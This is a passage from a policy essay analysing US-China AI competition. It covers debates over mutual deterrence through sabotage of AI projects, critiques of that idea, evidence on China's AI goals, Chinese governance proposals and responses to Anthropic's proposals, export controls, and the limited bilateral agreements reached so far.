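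If China would strike to stop the United States from getting decisively ahead, the plan to gain such a lead and then offer terms defeats itself. The lead would have to be big enough to make China bargain without looking big enough to make it strike. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, since he wants to make his offer before the losing side becomes desperate. Hendrycks and his co-authors would start from a standoff in which countries can disable each other's projects. They think those countries could go on to negotiate over sharing the benefits.

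Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so China would struggle to say which step went too far. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose drawing the line at AI research done without human involvement, which they also regard as the likeliest route to a sudden lead. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months to years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

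The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that a line is of little use if nobody can see who has crossed it. Satellites can spot a large data centre but cannot tell what the chips inside are doing, so a government could panic over a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. This is a fair defence against the charge that they created the problem, but it leaves open whether their plan would solve it. They would add inspections and checks on the location of chips, which require the kind of cooperation that deterrence is supposed to bring about.

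Critics also question the threat itself. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a response. Researchers at RAND, including Iskander Rehman, point out that a country that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project, because defending it diverts money and effort from research. That seems right, but a delay is much less than the equilibrium their comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it for good, and warns that if companies made their projects very hard to hack, missile strikes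 would be the only threat left.

China might also try to steal an American model. Wildeford and Delaney think it would very probably succeed, which would let it keep up even if its own industry could not. A reader defending *Superintelligence Strategy* classed theft as sabotage because it also narrows the gap. For a government in second place, copying the leader's model is safer than bombing its data centres and more attractive than giving up the right to compete.

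The critics have shown that MAIM would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence. Their arguments do less to weaken its underlying premise, that a government would try to stop a rival it believed was about to dominate it. Whether Beijing believes it faces that threat, or will come to believe it, depends on what it thinks AI is for.

### What Beijing wants from AI

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing for decisive superiority through AGI. He also argues that Americans who insist on such a race could bring it about.

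Chinese policy mostly supports him. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan, which measures success by use. Its targets for AI agents and smart devices are more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from factories to health care. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that April that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would probably have set different targets.

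William Hannas, who testified to Congress in 2023, before the commission's report, reads the evidence differently. In 2025 he and colleagues at Georgetown University argued that China is pursuing AGI by another route. They describe officials and institutes in Wuhan deploying AI across the whole city so that it can learn from the real world. If they are right, wide adoption is part of China's pursuit of AGI, and adoption targets are poor evidence that China is not interested in it. Chinese companies are also open about their ambitions. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main goal, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

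The most reasonable reading is that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the state helps them, pushes hard for domestic chips and gives priority to putting AI to use. The state could change course quickly, and American secrecy and talk of dominance would give it a reason to. The separation between American companies and the American government may reassure it less than Americans suppose. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

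The bargain's supporters rarely discuss how these aims affect it. If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, it would lose little by giving up superintelligence and might agree without first losing a race. If it wants AGI for its own sake, the bargain would require it to give up what it values most. And if it does not believe in superintelligence, it will see the bargain as an offer to trade a major industry for benefits that will never exist.

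### Chinese proposals and replies

China made its own offer on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the race. Premier Li Qiang opened an AI conference in Shanghai that day, and China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* there. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. China's plan gives the United Nations a central role and promises developing countries help with infrastructure, training and open models. It also calls for risk assessments, common safety standards and the sharing of information about threats.

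The plan sets no limit on how capable a model may be, and Beijing has obvious diplomatic reasons to present itself as the generous power, so the plan is weak evidence that China would accept restraint. It is better evidence of the kind of agreement China would want, in which every country has a seat. That is almost the opposite of an agreement in which a winning coalition sets the terms.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai responded to both of Anthropic's June 2026 proposals. They do not speak for the government, but their responses are some of the most detailed to come from China. Their *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) treats Amodei's coalition of democracies as an attempt to align Anthropic with American strategy and repair its relations with Trump. The researchers note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic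 use, and argue that the ban would apply everywhere if he were worried about humanity's safety. A Chinese official could easily distrust the coalition's promise of benefits for the same reason.

Their response to Anthropic's proposed pause, published two days later, was also sceptical. The Fudan University researchers argue that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities" and that the 1987 missile treaty is a poor model. Missiles changed slowly, while frontier models change within months and could go through several generations before negotiators finished. The researchers also point out that eight American companies had agreed in May to put advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which inspectors could not easily access, and that Anthropic's own engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos and plan offensive cyber operations.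 They doubt that anyone could arrange a verified pause and distrust the company proposing it, but they never say that China should refuse one.

China had a recent example of how quickly access to American AI can disappear. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Because the company could not easily separate users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. The order was unrelated to any bargain with China, and it also affected America's allies. But any country that received its share of AI's benefits through models in American data centres would have to plan for another order like it.

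In October 2026 China took a step towards withholding AI itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes a draft that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

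The draft export controls are consistent with China believing it has technology worth protecting, and they would give Beijing something else to offer in negotiations. They do not show that China is racing to AGI, because governments restrict exports of many valuable technologies, and the commerce ministry said that most AI would remain freely exportable. The exemptions also protect the open models that spread Chinese AI around the world. Still, China would have less use for such controls if it were preparing to accept permanent second place.

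### What the two governments have agreed so far

The limited evidence does not quite support the assumption, often made by those who want the United States to take the lead first, that China will not agree to anything important until it has lost the race.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round. The meeting shows that China would discuss AI risks while under export controls and when no one had a decisive lead, but it does not show that China would accept limits. It also suggests that China is likely to raise the controls in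 any such talks.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited a use of AI, applied equally to both countries, and did not depend on either being ahead. But it was probably easy to reach, because no government is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the United States had already adopted the rule for itself. The leaders set up no inspections, and the statement does not restrict what either country may build. It is good evidence that rivals can agree where their interests coincide, but it offers almost no evidence about whether they would pause frontier development, which would require each to give up something it wants.

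Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's account of the meeting listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. This was an invitation to talk and committed neither country to anything. The two governments have since announced no limit on how capable a model may be.

The trade truce they reached in Busan is more revealing. Three weeks earlier, China had announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. In Busan it suspended them for a year, while the United States cut some tariffs and suspended, for the same period, a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Although China was behind in chips and AI models, it got Washington to loosen an export control because it dominates the supply of rare earths, which American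 industry cannot do without. As long as China has leverage like that, an American lead of a year or two in AI is unlikely to make it accept terms that bind only China.
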